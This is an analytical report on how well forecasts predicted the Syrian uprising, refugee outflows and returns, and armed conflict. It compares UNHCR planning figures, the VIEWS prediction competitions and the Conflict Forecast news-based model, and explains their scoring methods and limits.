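The best-known claim to have predicted the Arab uprisings is based on food prices. Marco Lagi, Karla Bertrand and Yaneer Bar-Yam of the New England Complex Systems Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, report that they sent the US government an analysis on 13 December 2010 warning that food prices could cause unrest and political instability. Four days later the Tunisian fruit seller Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire, and the protests that followed started the uprisings.

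*The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East*, published in August 2011, compares dates of unrest with the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's food price index. It finds that riots clustered around two price peaks, in 2008 and 2011. The researchers estimated that unrest becomes likely when the index rises above about 210.

The December warning is stronger evidence than the danger line because it was a live forecast. Its timing was very good, although it concerned a worldwide risk and did not single out Syria. The researchers drew the line after they knew when the unrest had happened, and with only two peaks to fit, many lines would have separated the bad months from the good ones.

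A world price can also indicate when unrest is likely, but not where. Wheat rose from 157 dollars a tonne in June 2010 to 326 dollars in February 2011, and every importing country faced the same increase. A forecaster could narrow the list to the countries that depend most on imports. Werrell and colleagues list the ten that imported the most wheat per person: the United Arab Emirates, Libya, Israel, Jordan, Algeria, Tunisia, Yemen, Egypt, Iraq and Cuba. Rulers lost power in Libya, Tunisia, Yemen and Egypt, so a forecaster who had warned of all ten would have been right about four, which is far better than chance in a year when most governments survived. But Syria is not on the list, so this method would have missed the uprising that led to by far the most refugees.

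### The drought argument

Syria's harvests had been failing since 2007. In the north-eastern province of Hasakah, close to three-quarters of the most vulnerable farming households lost their whole crop, and herders in the region lost about 85 per cent of their animals. The UN and the Red Cross reported in 2009 that more than 800,000 people had lost their entire livelihood. The government had made matters worse by subsidising wheat and cotton, which need a lot of water, and by encouraging wasteful irrigation. The number of wells rose by 63 per cent between 1999 and 2007.

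In 2015 the climate scientist Colin Kelley and colleagues argued in *Climate Change in the Fertile Crescent and Implications of the Recent Syrian Drought* that greenhouse gas emissions had made a drought as long and severe as Syria's more than twice as likely. They argued that the drought pushed as many as 1.5 million people from the countryside to the edges of the cities, and that this influx, on top of poor government and an earlier influx of Iraqi refugees, contributed to the unrest. They called the drought a catalyst and did not claim that it alone caused the war.

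Jan Selby and colleagues disputed all three steps in *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War Revisited* (2017). They found no clear evidence that human-made climate change had contributed to the drought, argued that far fewer than 1.5 million people had moved because of it, and found no solid evidence that those who moved helped to start the war. They also pointed to cuts in fuel and fertiliser subsidies, which hurt farmers in the same years and would have pushed some of them off the land even without the drought.

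The dispute over the number of migrants matters most, because the third step depends on that number, and here the critics have the better case. Other figures from the period are much lower. A January 2011 report gave 200,000 people for the villages around Aleppo, and a UN estimate gave 50,000 families for all of 2010, though neither covers the entire drought. Werrell and colleagues took the 1.5 million from a 2012 magazine article by Shahrzad Mohtadi, who later became a co-author of Kelley's, so the figure's appearance in both papers is not independent confirmation. The first step is harder for an outsider to settle, because it depends on how well climate models separate a long-term drying trend from natural variation in a region where rainfall differs greatly from year to year.

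Even if Kelley and colleagues are right on every point about what contributed to the war, they have not shown that anyone could have forecast it, because a forecast depends on how often war follows a drought. If a country has a 2 per cent chance of a new crisis in an ordinary year, which is close to the base rate in the task force's data, and a severe drought doubles that chance, then drought is a real cause of crises, and half of those in drought years would not have happened without it. But 96 of every 100 countries with a severe drought would still get through the year without a crisis.

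Werrell and colleagues list six major droughts in West Asia between 1998 and 2010, including one that affected 37 million people in Iran and an earlier one in Syria that affected 329,000. Only the last, Syria's drought of 2008 to 2010, came shortly before a domestic uprising that became a civil war. Drought alone would therefore have been a poor warning sign, though six cases are too few to estimate the probability of war after a drought.

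UN agencies had been publishing figures on Syria's drought-ruined farms for two years when the *New York Times* reported on them in October 2010. The drought was therefore a missed opportunity for aid, whatever role it played in the war. Werrell and Femia first published their analysis of drought and unrest in Syria in February 2012, when the uprising was almost a year old.

### How many refugees planners expected

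The outflow from Syria in the first year of the uprising gave little indication of how large it would be in the second. In the EconAI figures in UNHCR's workshop slides, it rose from 354 people per million inhabitants in 2010 to 559 in 2011, just over the team's crisis threshold, and then to 105,400 in 2012. A naive forecast made at the end of 2011 would have correctly predicted a crisis in 2012 but understated the outflow by a factor of 189.

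The 2012 figure may include people who had not left Syria, because EconAI adds together all of UNHCR's categories of displaced people. In a country of about 21 million, it comes to some 2.2 million people, several times the number registered as refugees in the region by the end of that year. Counting only registered refugees would still give a rise of roughly fiftyfold.

From March 2012 UNHCR coordinated a series of Syria Regional Response Plans. Each had a planning figure, the number of refugees for whom aid agencies asked donors to pay. The table compares these figures with the number of people who had registered, or were waiting to register, in the neighbouring countries and Egypt. All counts are rounded.

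| Plan issued | Refugees at the time | Planned for | Planning figure | Refugees on that date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | under 50,000 | September 2012 | 100,000 | 290,000 | 66% too low |
| June 2012 | under 100,000 | end of 2012 | 185,000 | 600,000 | 69% too low |
| September 2012 | 290,000 | end of 2012 | 710,000 | 600,000 | 18% too high |
| December 2012 | 500,000 | June 2013 | 1.1 million | 1.7 million | 35% too low |
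| June 2013 | 1.6 million | end of 2013 | 3.45 million | 2.3 million | 50% too high |
| December 2013 | 2.3 million | end of 2014 | 4.1 million | 3.7 million | 11% too high |

Three of the planners' figures were too low and three were too high. The early ones were too low because the exodus was accelerating. The June 2012 plan allowed for the number of refugees to double in six months, but it tripled in three. By mid-2013 the planners had come to expect acceleration, but they overestimated it. They allowed for about 1.85 million new refugees in the second half of the year, and about 700,000 came, partly because neighbouring governments were making their borders harder to cross.

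The plans were still more accurate than a forecast of no change in the number of refugees in five of the six cases. The exception was June 2013, when the plan was about 1.15 million too high and a forecast of no change would have been about 700,000 too low.

The later errors also look smaller because the plans forecast the total number of refugees, and by late 2013 most of the people counted in the forecast had already arrived. This has little to do with forecasting skill. The last plan's total was only 11 per cent too high, but it allowed for 1.8 million new refugees when about 1.4 million came, which is 29 per cent too high.

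Planning figures are not quite forecasts, because planners may prefer to guess high. Running out of tents does more harm than having too many, and agencies know that donors seldom pay the full amount requested. But the plans gave no range or probability, so donors could not tell whether a figure was a best guess or included a margin for caution.

Bijak proposes a more modest tool for decisions that agencies must make within days or weeks, using the Syrian exodus from 2012 to 2014, before large numbers travelled on to Europe, as his example. Analysts track the average daily change in arrivals and, as in factory quality control, set upper and lower bounds for its normal variation. When the change crosses a bound, the trend has probably shifted and the agency should consider sending more staff and supplies. The method cannot forecast a year-end total, but planners could have used it in the summer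 of 2012 to see that their June figure was already out of date.

### Forecasts of the return

Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024, after a rebel offensive that lasted less than two weeks. Refugees began to go home the next day, and planners then had to forecast returns. About 6 million Syrians were refugees at the time, most of them in neighbouring countries.

UNHCR first projected that up to 1 million refugees would return between January and June 2025. By June about 640,000 had done so, according to North Press' *UNHCR reports 7.4 M IDPs, 16.5 M in need of aid*. In February 2025 UNHCR (2025) estimated that up to 1.5 million refugees could return over the whole year, in a best case that depended on security, effective government and foreign investment. It added that up to 2 million internally displaced people could go home.

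These figures were close. UNHCR's *Syria Operational Update December 2025* (2026) counted 1,354,245 returned refugees and 1,955,879 returned internally displaced people by the end of the year, or 90 and 98 per cent of the best-case figures. Both counts include people who returned in the last weeks of 2024, which makes the projection look slightly more accurate than it was. A separate UN forecast of 200,000 returns from Jordan by the end of 2025, reported in The Jordan Times' *UN predicts 200,000 Syrian refugees will return from Jordan*, was also close, since about 176,000 people had left by then.

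UNHCR expected the pace of returns to hold or increase in 2026. It projected that 1 million to 1.6 million refugees would return, according to Humanitarian Action's *Syria Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan 2026*. UNHCR's representative in Syria, Gonzalo Vargas Llosa, gave the lower figure in Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNHCR Official Expects One Million Syrian Refugees to Return in 2026*.

Returns slowed in 2026. In November, Alhurra's *Historic Wave* (Hamza al-Saud, 2026) cited a UNHCR report of just over 366,000 returns that year from Lebanon, Türkiye and Jordan, and over 1.8 million from all countries since Assad fell. Subtracting the total at the end of 2025 from the second figure gives roughly 450,000 returns for 2026, less than half the lower end of the projection, with about six weeks of the year left.

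One input to the projection was a survey in which 80 per cent of refugees said they wanted to return one day and 18 per cent intended to do so within 12 months. Eighteen per cent of the 4.5 million refugees registered in the region in November 2025 would be 810,000 people. UNHCR thought this figure too low because the survey left out Türkiye, the largest source of returns. About one refugee in ten actually went home. Stated intentions are a weak guide to returns when many conditions must be met before people can act on them.

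UNHCR's country plans show where the shortfall was. Together they planned for 645,000 returns, fewer than the overall projection. UNHCR's *Returns to Syria* (2026) compared these plans with actual returns up to 31 May, 42 per cent of the way through the year.

| Country | Planned returns in 2026 | Returns by 31 May | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 300,000 | 72,589 | 24% |
| Lebanon | 200,000 | 133,146 | 67% |
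| Jordan | 75,000 | 20,680 | 28% |
| Egypt | 45,000 | 14,923 | 33% |
| Iraq | 25,000 | 1,323 | 5% |

Returns from Jordan fell from about 3,000 people a week in 2025 to between 1,000 and 1,300, partly because the refugees who found it easiest to leave had already gone. UNHCR and the World Bank found that those still in Jordan were generally poorer than those who had returned, and that some could not afford the journey because of their debts. A projection that extends the 2025 pace does not account for this difference. Refugees also had reason to wait because many houses in Syria were in ruins and work was scarce. By the end of May, UNHCR had received only 30 per cent of the money it needed for its Syria response.

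UNHCR's less precise forecast did better. Its *Syria Global Appeal 2026 situation overview* (2025) projected that returns would continue but that most refugees would stay in their host countries into the medium term.

Lebanon was the only country from which returns were ahead of plan, because fighting between Israel and Hezbollah escalated into a new war in March 2026. Of the returnees UNHCR interviewed that month, 55 per cent gave security as their reason for leaving Lebanon. By May only 7 per cent did, and family was the main reason. The planners had assumed that people would go back because Syria was improving, but their number for Lebanon was close to right partly because people were fleeing the fighting.

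It is also unclear how many people returned from Lebanon. Syria's border authority estimated that 444,389 Syrians crossed from Lebanon between 2 March and 31 May, more than three times the number of returns UNHCR counted in the first five months of the year. Some may have been sheltering from the bombing and planning to go back to Lebanon. About 108,000 Syrians also arrived in Lebanon between the fall of Assad and November 2025, many of them after massacres on the Syrian coast in March 2025.

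## VIEWS and its public forecasting competitions

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) makes forecasts month by month and, in some regions, for areas much smaller than a country, whereas the models that missed the Syrian war used yearly data on whole countries. Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run it jointly and publish new forecasts every month for up to three years ahead, according to Uppsala University's *VIEWS* page. VIEWS forecasts deaths, so its users have to estimate for themselves how many people will flee. Its team has twice invited other researchers to publish forecasts before the outcome was known and then scored them all by the same rules, which is rare in this field.

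### How VIEWS produces a forecast

VIEWS forecasts monthly deaths in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. The death counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). UCDP puts massacres of civilians and fights between militias in other categories, although they can also force large numbers of people to flee. Most of the killing in Rwanda in 1994 would fall outside the state-based count.

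The country forecasts cover the world. The local forecasts cover 13,110 cells in Africa and the Middle East, each half a degree wide, like the cells UNHCR uses. The team expected to extend the cells to the rest of the world in 2025, but PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the project's database, built in 2020 and 2021, cannot handle global coverage without extensive rewriting.

UCDP releases provisional death counts every month, about a month behind events. VIEWS combines them with ACLED's event data, World Bank statistics, V-Dem's democracy scores and data on geography and climate. VIEWS (2022), a technical report, commits the team to using public data and publishing regular checks of the system's accuracy, so outsiders can test it.

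Forecasts for next month and for three years from now need different information, so the team trains each model 36 times, once for each month ahead. With data up to December 2015, for example, the first version forecasts January 2016 and the last forecasts December 2018. VIEWS then combines many models into an ensemble, a weighted average of their forecasts. An earlier ensemble gave every model equal weight, and Hegre et al. found that a few poor models had made it harder to tell apart places at high and low risk. They revised the set of models and gave the better ones more weight.

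In December 2025 VIEWS forecast 28,300 deaths in Ukraine in 2026, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine, and 4,300 in Sudan, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025), a PRIO press release. The Ukrainian figure was less than half the 59,600 deaths that UCDP had recorded there from January to October 2025. It is a mean over many possible outcomes, including an end to the war, so it does not imply that VIEWS expected the war to continue at half its strength. A 50 per cent chance of 56,600 deaths and a 50 per cent chance of none would have the same mean.

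The press release also reports that VIEWS correctly named six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. These results are hard to judge without knowing how many countries one would get right by repeating the previous year's ten, since most large wars last longer than a year.

The British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, but PRIO says they rarely tell the team how. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is using the forecasts to build a conflict index that could trigger funding before a food crisis, but it has not yet launched the scheme. VIEWS has also been working on forecasts of the number of people in need of aid, which would be closer to what relief agencies plan for. That work is behind schedule, and the final models may be less ambitious than the team first planned.

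### The escalation competition of 2020-21

By 2020 VIEWS could forecast fairly well where fighting would continue, but it still predicted sharp rises and falls in violence poorly. That March the team invited researchers to forecast the change in deaths instead of the level. According to *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022), entrants had data up to August 2020 and had to submit by 30 September. They forecast each month from October 2020 to March 2021 for African countries, for grid cells in Africa, or for both. They also supplied hindcasts for 2017 to 2019, because six months contain few changes on which to judge a model.

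The organisers measured change with logarithms:

change = ln(deaths in the forecast month + 1) − ln(deaths in the last month of data + 1)

This makes a rise from 100 deaths to 270 count about the same as a rise from 1,000 to 2,700. Adding one keeps the formula defined when nobody has died, but it also means that a small new conflict adds slightly more to the score than a tenfold escalation of an existing one. A rise from 0 to 10 deaths counts as 2.4, and a rise from 10 to 100 as 2.2.

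Fifteen teams submitted 17 sets of forecasts, nine for countries and eight for grid cells. Many entries relied mainly on each place's record of violence, using neural networks or other methods to find patterns over time. These entries did well where fighting was already under way but poorly where it was new. Entries that used faster-moving signals, such as newspaper text or Wikipedia statistics, were better equipped to anticipate new outbreaks.

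#### Did the entries beat a forecast of no change?

Whether the entries beat a forecast of no change depends on the error measure. The main one, mean squared error, squares each miss, so a single large miss can outweigh many small ones. By this measure, some entries beat the no-change forecast, both for countries and for grid cells. The organisers also devised TADDA, which uses the absolute size of each miss and adds a penalty for getting the direction wrong. On TADDA, the no-change forecast beat every country entry.

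Suppose, for example, that violence stays the same in nine months out of ten and rises by 10 units in the tenth. A forecaster who knows this, but not which month it will be, could forecast the average rise of 1 unit every month. The squared errors then add up to 90, against 100 for a forecast of no change, while the plain errors add up to 18, against 10. Accounting for the small risk therefore improves the forecaster's score on squared error but worsens it on plain error. For this reason, the independent committee that judged the competition set TADDA aside and ranked accuracy by squared error.

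This also explains why the organisers' summaries seem inconsistent. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) reported that models could forecast changes some months ahead better than a baseline. The organisers' later article on their second competition reported that a forecast of no change beat most of the models on common measures.

#### Why an average of the entries did well

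The organisers averaged all the entries, giving more weight to those that had done best on 2017 to 2019. Vesco and colleagues report that this ensemble was significantly better than the average entry.

Part of this result is arithmetic. Suppose the true value is 10 and two models forecast 4 and 14. Their squared errors are 36 and 16, which average 26. The mean of the two forecasts is 9, and its squared error is only 1, because one model was too low and the other too high. In general, the squared error of an unweighted average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. An unweighted average therefore never has a larger squared error than its members have on average, and its advantage grows as their forecasts differ more. The entries' forecasts did differ, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 between country forecasts and mostly below 0.5 between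 cell forecasts.

The ensemble did not beat the best entry for either countries or cells. But nobody knew in September 2020 which entry would turn out best. A model by Lindholm and colleagues had scored poorly on 2017 to 2019 and then did well on the live months. An ensemble protects its users against choosing the wrong model, even if it is somewhat less accurate than a lucky choice.

Averaging models does not correct the error when most of them are wrong in the same direction. The ensemble predicted that violence in Ethiopia would decline between August 2020 and March 2021, but war broke out in the northern region of Tigray in November 2020, and tens of thousands of people fled to Sudan within weeks. The ensemble also predicted a decline in the Central African Republic, where a dispute over a former president's candidacy led to a surge in fighting in December.

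### The 2023/24 challenge: forecasting a range of outcomes

A single-number forecast is least useful before a war starts. If a peaceful country has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe, the best single guess is still that nothing will happen. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, compare two countries. The first has a 99 per cent chance of no deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths. The second has a 40 per cent chance of no deaths and a 60 per cent chance of one death. Both means are close to one death (1.2 and 0.6), but only the first country needs a contingency plan.

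The second competition therefore asked for probability distributions. For each month and place, entrants could submit up to 1,000 simulated death counts. If 30 of the 1,000 were above 500, the model gave a 3 per cent chance of more than 500 deaths. Thirteen teams took part, with funding from the German foreign ministry. They used data up to April 2024 to forecast every month from July 2024 to June 2025, three to fourteen months ahead, for countries worldwide or for cells in Africa and the Middle East.

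Entrants had to submit their live forecasts by 23 June 2024, and they also submitted hindcasts for each year from 2018 to 2023. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) published the rules and a description of the entries in July 2024. PRIO (2024) put the live forecasts on a public website, where anyone could check them against the monthly death counts from August on.

#### The continuous ranked probability score

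The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which compares a whole distribution with what happened. It starts from F(x), the forecast probability that the number of deaths will be x or fewer. If the true number turns out to be y, a perfect forecast would have given a probability of 0 for every number below y and 1 from y upwards. The score squares the gap between the forecast and this ideal at each x and adds up the results:

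CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

The term 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the absolute difference between the forecast and the observed value.

Suppose a country has nine quiet months and one month with 100 deaths, and three forecasters each repeat a single forecast for all ten months.

| Forecast for each month | Score in a quiet month | Score in the violent month | Average over ten months |
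|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly no deaths | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 per cent chance of 100 deaths | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| 50 per cent chance of 100 deaths | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In a quiet month, the second forecaster gave a 90 per cent chance of no deaths when the ideal was 100 per cent. The gap of 0.1 squares to 0.01, which adds up to a score of 1 over 100 possible death counts. In the violent month, the gap of 0.9 squares to 0.81, for a score of 81. This forecaster has the best average because the stated probabilities match how often violence occurs. A score that rewards forecasters for giving their honest probabilities is called "proper".

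The example also shows how little calibration improves the score. The calibrated forecast scores 9, while the one that ruled out violence scores 10. If violence came in one month in a hundred, the average scores would be 0.99 and 1. In the real data, 87 per cent of country-months and 99 per cent of cell-months have no deaths, so it is hard to do much better than forecasting zero everywhere.

#### The benchmarks

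The organisers compared the entries with simple rules. The table gives their average scores for countries from 2018 to 2023.

| Benchmark | What it forecasts | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | No deaths anywhere | 56.8 |
| Last month | The last recorded month, repeated with a little random variation | 158.2 |
| Conflictology | Each of the country's last 12 months of data, all equally likely | 49.4 |
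| Global history | Months drawn at random from any country in the past 20 years | 56.2 |

Repeating the last month was the worst rule by far, mostly because of a score of 679 in 2023. Its forecasts for that year started from October 2022, so they probably carried forward the very high death toll of the war in Tigray, which ended in a peace deal in early November. Conflictology was the best rule, with a score 13 per cent lower than forecasting zero. The organisers added it later, on the advice of their scoring committee, after Simon Drauz and Friederike Becker had entered a model based on the same idea.

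#### How the entries did

In February 2025, eight months into the forecast year, PRIO reported that conflictology led the rankings for both countries and cells. The closest country entry was Randahl and Vegelius's model, described in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models* (2024). It sorts countries into predefined states of conflict, estimates the chance of moving from one state to another, and forecasts deaths separately for each state. A statistical model by Patrick Brandt came next. Among the entries for cells, models from the Center for Crisis Early Warning at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich ranked highest.

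A rule that uses only the past 12 months of data was therefore ahead of every entry, although it can never warn of a new war, because it gives violence a probability of zero in any country that had no deaths in those months. The rule could still lead because a few large wars dominate the average score. In the 12 months from August 2024, almost the same period, Ukraine had 57,166 conflict deaths, more than the next four countries combined, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025). A forecaster who does well on Ukraine can miss several small new conflicts with little effect on the average score.

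The Munich team kept its lead on the live forecasts. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) report in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* that their models ranked first among all contributions for cells. That comparison leaves out the benchmarks, so the February ranking is better evidence of whether the entries could beat a simple rule.

Their models first estimate the chance of any deaths in a cell, then how many there would be if there were any. If the first step gives a 30 per cent chance, 300 of the 1,000 simulated counts come from the second step and the other 700 are zeros. The table compares the team's main model on the hindcasts with two benchmarks, one that forecasts zero everywhere and one that uses the past 12 months in the cell and the cells around it.

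| Year | Munich model | Exactly zero | Cell and neighbours | Lead over the better benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 5% |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.123 | 4% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.928 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.131 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.250 | 4% |

The model was ahead every year, but its lead almost vanished in 2021 and 2022, when the war in Ethiopia pushed up the death toll. Mittermaier and colleagues argue that such small gaps understate the improvement. They simulated forecasts of varying quality and found that, with so many zeros in the data, a sizable gain in accuracy barely changes the score. When they counted only countries and years with some violence, their models clearly beat the benchmarks. This defence is fair, although users cannot know in advance which countries will have violence.

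### What limits the forecasts

Mittermaier and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that better data and models could reduce from uncertainty that comes from chance, since similar situations can end differently. In many countries, local data on the economy or politics arrive too late or do not exist, which leaves forecasters mainly with the record of past violence.

This reliance on past violence helps explain why their models, like other systems, are better at forecasting where people will die than when. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99 per cent of the simulated death counts for 2018 were zero, but a significant number of people died there. Elsewhere the model forecast a raised risk in cells close to fighting that never reached them. The same reliance may be one reason why Rød, Gåsste and Hegre found that warning systems mostly rate the same countries as most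 at risk.

A large set of inputs may improve forecasts less than one would expect. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes HydraNet, a neural network that uses only where and when violence has occurred, with no political or economic data. In hindcasts, it had higher average precision than the 2020 version of VIEWS for all three of UCDP's types of violence. This does not show that HydraNet would beat the current version of VIEWS.

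It is also unclear how far ahead such patterns can help. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests a model that matches the shape of recent violence to earlier episodes, and compares it with the live VIEWS forecasts for 2022 and 2023. The model forecasts six months ahead, on the grounds that 12 months is probably too far ahead for reliable forecasts of this kind. VIEWS forecasts up to 36 months ahead. Its most distant forecasts can still show which places tend to have wars, but they are unlikely to identify the month in which a war will escalate.

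The death counts are themselves uncertain. PRIO lists a recent study by the team that combined expert judgements with simulations to estimate how far off the recorded numbers could be. A forecast can look wrong because the count was wrong, and since the count is also the model's main input, the error can carry over into later forecasts.

### Raleigh's objection

Clionadh Raleigh, the head of ACLED, which supplies data to VIEWS, argued in April 2025 that the field should "stop pretending we accurately predict conflict". In ACLED's *Early warning and fundamentals*, she distinguishes prediction, which looks one to 30 years ahead and often tries to anticipate new wars, from warning, which relies on evidence of short-term patterns. She thinks analysts can do warning well.

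Raleigh first argues that no model has ever predicted anything surprising about conflict. Anyone could guess that India and Pakistan would fight soon, she wrote, and the timing would depend on events inside both countries. (They fought for four days that May.) She thinks planners would gain more from knowing where India would strike and how Pakistan would respond. She also argues that modelling has replaced knowledge of the places being modelled, and that long-range predictions let institutions avoid admitting that they do not know what will happen next week. She asks forecasters what causes conflict and whether the United States will attack Iran, which it did two months later. She thinks answering either question requires understanding how leaders and armed groups pursue their aims, and that models don't capture this.

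ACLED also publishes forecasts through its Conflict Alert System (CAST), which uses the organisation's event data to forecast how many battles, explosions and attacks on civilians each country will have, up to six months ahead. The forecasts are updated monthly. Raleigh counts CAST as warning because of its short horizon, but it is still a statistical model trained on past events, and its forecasts cover the same months as the first part of a VIEWS forecast. Her objection therefore applies mainly to longer horizons and new wars, and much less to the use of models in general.

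The competitions largely support her on new wars. The 2020 ensemble forecast a decline in violence in Ethiopia just before the country's worst war in decades, and in early 2025 a rule that cannot predict any new war was ahead of every entry. The judges of the first competition made a similar complaint to hers about usefulness, writing that models based on past violence are of limited value to diplomats, who cannot change a country's past.

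The VIEWS team had conceded part of this before Raleigh wrote. In 2022, Vesco and colleagues said that accuracy probably has a ceiling because conflict is inherently uncertain, and that models should add to practitioners' judgement without replacing it. They maintained, however, that some of the signal is real over a period of months. Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, and his colleagues do not expect forecasts to prevent many wars and think using them to limit the harm is more realistic. In December 2025, Hegre called the VIEWS forecasts best estimates, "not certainties".

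The modellers' best answer to Raleigh is that anyone can check their forecasts, including the failures. She offers no comparable record for analysts who work from fundamentals. An analyst who gave probabilities for an attack on Iran and a few hundred other possible events could be scored like a model. Until enough analysts do this, the competitions can show that the models forecast new wars poorly, but not that experts forecast them any better.

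## Conflict Forecast: reading the news for new wars and new refugee flows

Hannes Mueller, Christopher Rauh and their EconAI team run Conflict Forecast, which focuses on predicting new wars from early signs in newspapers. The rule that led the VIEWS rankings in early 2025 cannot predict a new war, because it only repeats the past year's death count. Conflict Forecast publishes the risk of violence each month for more than 170 countries and about 65,000 grid cells, according to *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024). The team later built a model on top of Conflict Forecast that predicts how many people will flee.

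### From newspaper articles to a risk score

The articles come from the *New York Times*, the *Economist* and three news services. An article counts towards a country if the headline or opening paragraph names the country or its capital. BBC Monitor, which translates and summarises foreign media, supplies 3.6 million articles, about 70 per cent of those that Mueller and colleagues list by source.

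A topic model then reduces the articles to 15 topics. It treats each article as a mix of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words, so an economics topic gives high probabilities to "economy", "inflation" and "investment". The algorithm adjusts the topics and the mixes to fit the words in the articles. The researchers do not tell it which subjects matter for war, and the labels they give the topics afterwards do not affect the forecasts. They use few topics because otherwise some would form around a single war or country and be of little use elsewhere.

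Averaging over a country's articles gives each topic's share of its news for the month. One month's news is noisy, so the model also uses a running average, which the researchers call a stock:

stock = Σ (0.8ᵏ × w × x) / Σ (0.8ᵏ × w)

Here x is the topic's share k months ago, and w is the amount of text about the country that month. If the amount of text is constant, the latest month makes up 20 per cent of the stock, and the month three months before it makes up about 10 per cent. A military topic that jumps from 5 to 15 per cent of the news for one month therefore raises the stock from 5 to 7 per cent.

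The last step is a random forest, which averages the results of several hundred decision trees. Each tree takes a different random sample of past data and splits it repeatedly into higher-risk and lower-risk groups. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, give a simplified example in which the first split is on the stock of news on international relations. Violence broke out in the following month in 3.8 per cent of all cases, 4.1 per cent of those with little such news and 1.9 per cent of the rest. The forest also uses the number of months since the last death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths and since the last with at least 500.

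To test the method, Mueller and Rauh made hindcasts for every month from February 2005 to August 2020. For each one, they re-estimated the topics and retrained the forest using only earlier data. Estimating the topics once on all the news would have been quicker, but the forecasts for 2010 would then have used topics shaped by the Syrian war. They published the final version of the study in an economics journal (Mueller and Rauh 2022).

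### The hard problem

Mueller and Rauh count a country as in conflict in any month with at least one death from organised violence, including attacks on civilians and fighting between militias. An onset is the first such month after a period of peace, and their data contain 2,112. Just after violence stops, the risk of it restarting within a month is close to 40 per cent. This monthly risk falls steadily, to about 0.2 per cent beyond ten years of peace. Almost 90 per cent of onsets come within two years of earlier violence, a pattern that researchers call the conflict trap.

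A forecaster who knows only when the last conflict death occurred can therefore rank most cases well, but officials usually know already that a country just out of a war is at risk. Mueller and Rauh use "the hard problem" to mean forecasting violence in countries with no recent history of it, and they tested this on countries that had gone at least ten years without a conflict death. The table gives the AUROC for forecasts one month ahead.

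| Inputs | All onsets | Onsets after ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Time since past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Text adds nothing to the overall score. In the hard cases, it improves the model's ranking from little better than guessing to fairly good, though the score is uncertain (0.72 to 0.86) because such onsets are rare. Text forecasts better than past violence once a country has been at peace for about 30 months. The combined model scores 0.73 for hard onsets up to a year ahead.

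The researchers then added predictors like the task force's and the prices of 60 commodities, but neither consistently improved the forecasts. The choice of algorithm may not matter much either. *Beyond Closed Doors*, a thesis, tested three open-source methods on the data behind Conflict Forecast and VIEWS and found that they could match or slightly beat the existing models (*Beyond Closed Doors An Open Source AI Framework for Forecasting Armed Conflict* (2025)).

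As one would expect, news about terrorism takes up almost twice as large a share of the text before a hard onset as in other months. News about the economy, trade and transport takes up a smaller share than usual before an onset, and the random forest uses this too, though experts drawing up a list of warning signs might well leave it out.

### How many of the warnings are right

A model with an AUROC of 0.79 can still raise many false alarms when the base rate is 0.2 per cent. In 100,000 months in countries with a long peace, about 200 would have an onset. At a cut-off that raises a false alarm in a tenth of the quiet months, the model might catch about 90 of these onsets but would also raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one warning in a hundred would be right.

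Precision is higher for a more serious event and a longer horizon. Mueller and colleagues also forecast armed conflict, which they define as at least 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month, or ten deaths in a country of 20 million. For onsets within the next 12 months in countries with more than five years of peace, precision is about 20 per cent at a recall of 20 per cent, compared with a base rate of only a few per cent. If there were 50 such onsets, the model would predict 10, miss 40 and raise about 40 false alarms. For onsets of all kinds, precision is above 80 per cent at a recall of 50 per cent, mainly because many occur in countries that were recently at war.

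The website publishes two sets of forecasts, one from text alone and one that combines text with past violence. The text forecasts react more strongly to the news. In a test of predicting the level of violence three months ahead, the text model caught 82 per cent of escalations and the combined model 71 per cent. But of the 21,344 cases where the level did not change, the text model got about 10,200 (48 per cent) wrong and the combined model about 2,800 (13 per cent). Mueller and colleagues recommend the combined forecasts for average accuracy and the text forecasts as an extra source of red flags.

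Unlike the task force model, Conflict Forecast has kept a fairly steady AUROC, even through the Arab uprisings and the pandemic. Retraining every month may help, since new kinds of conflict onset enter the data quickly. The evidence for the early years is a little weaker, because the researchers tuned the model's settings on hindcasts that begin in 2010 and then included those years in the results.

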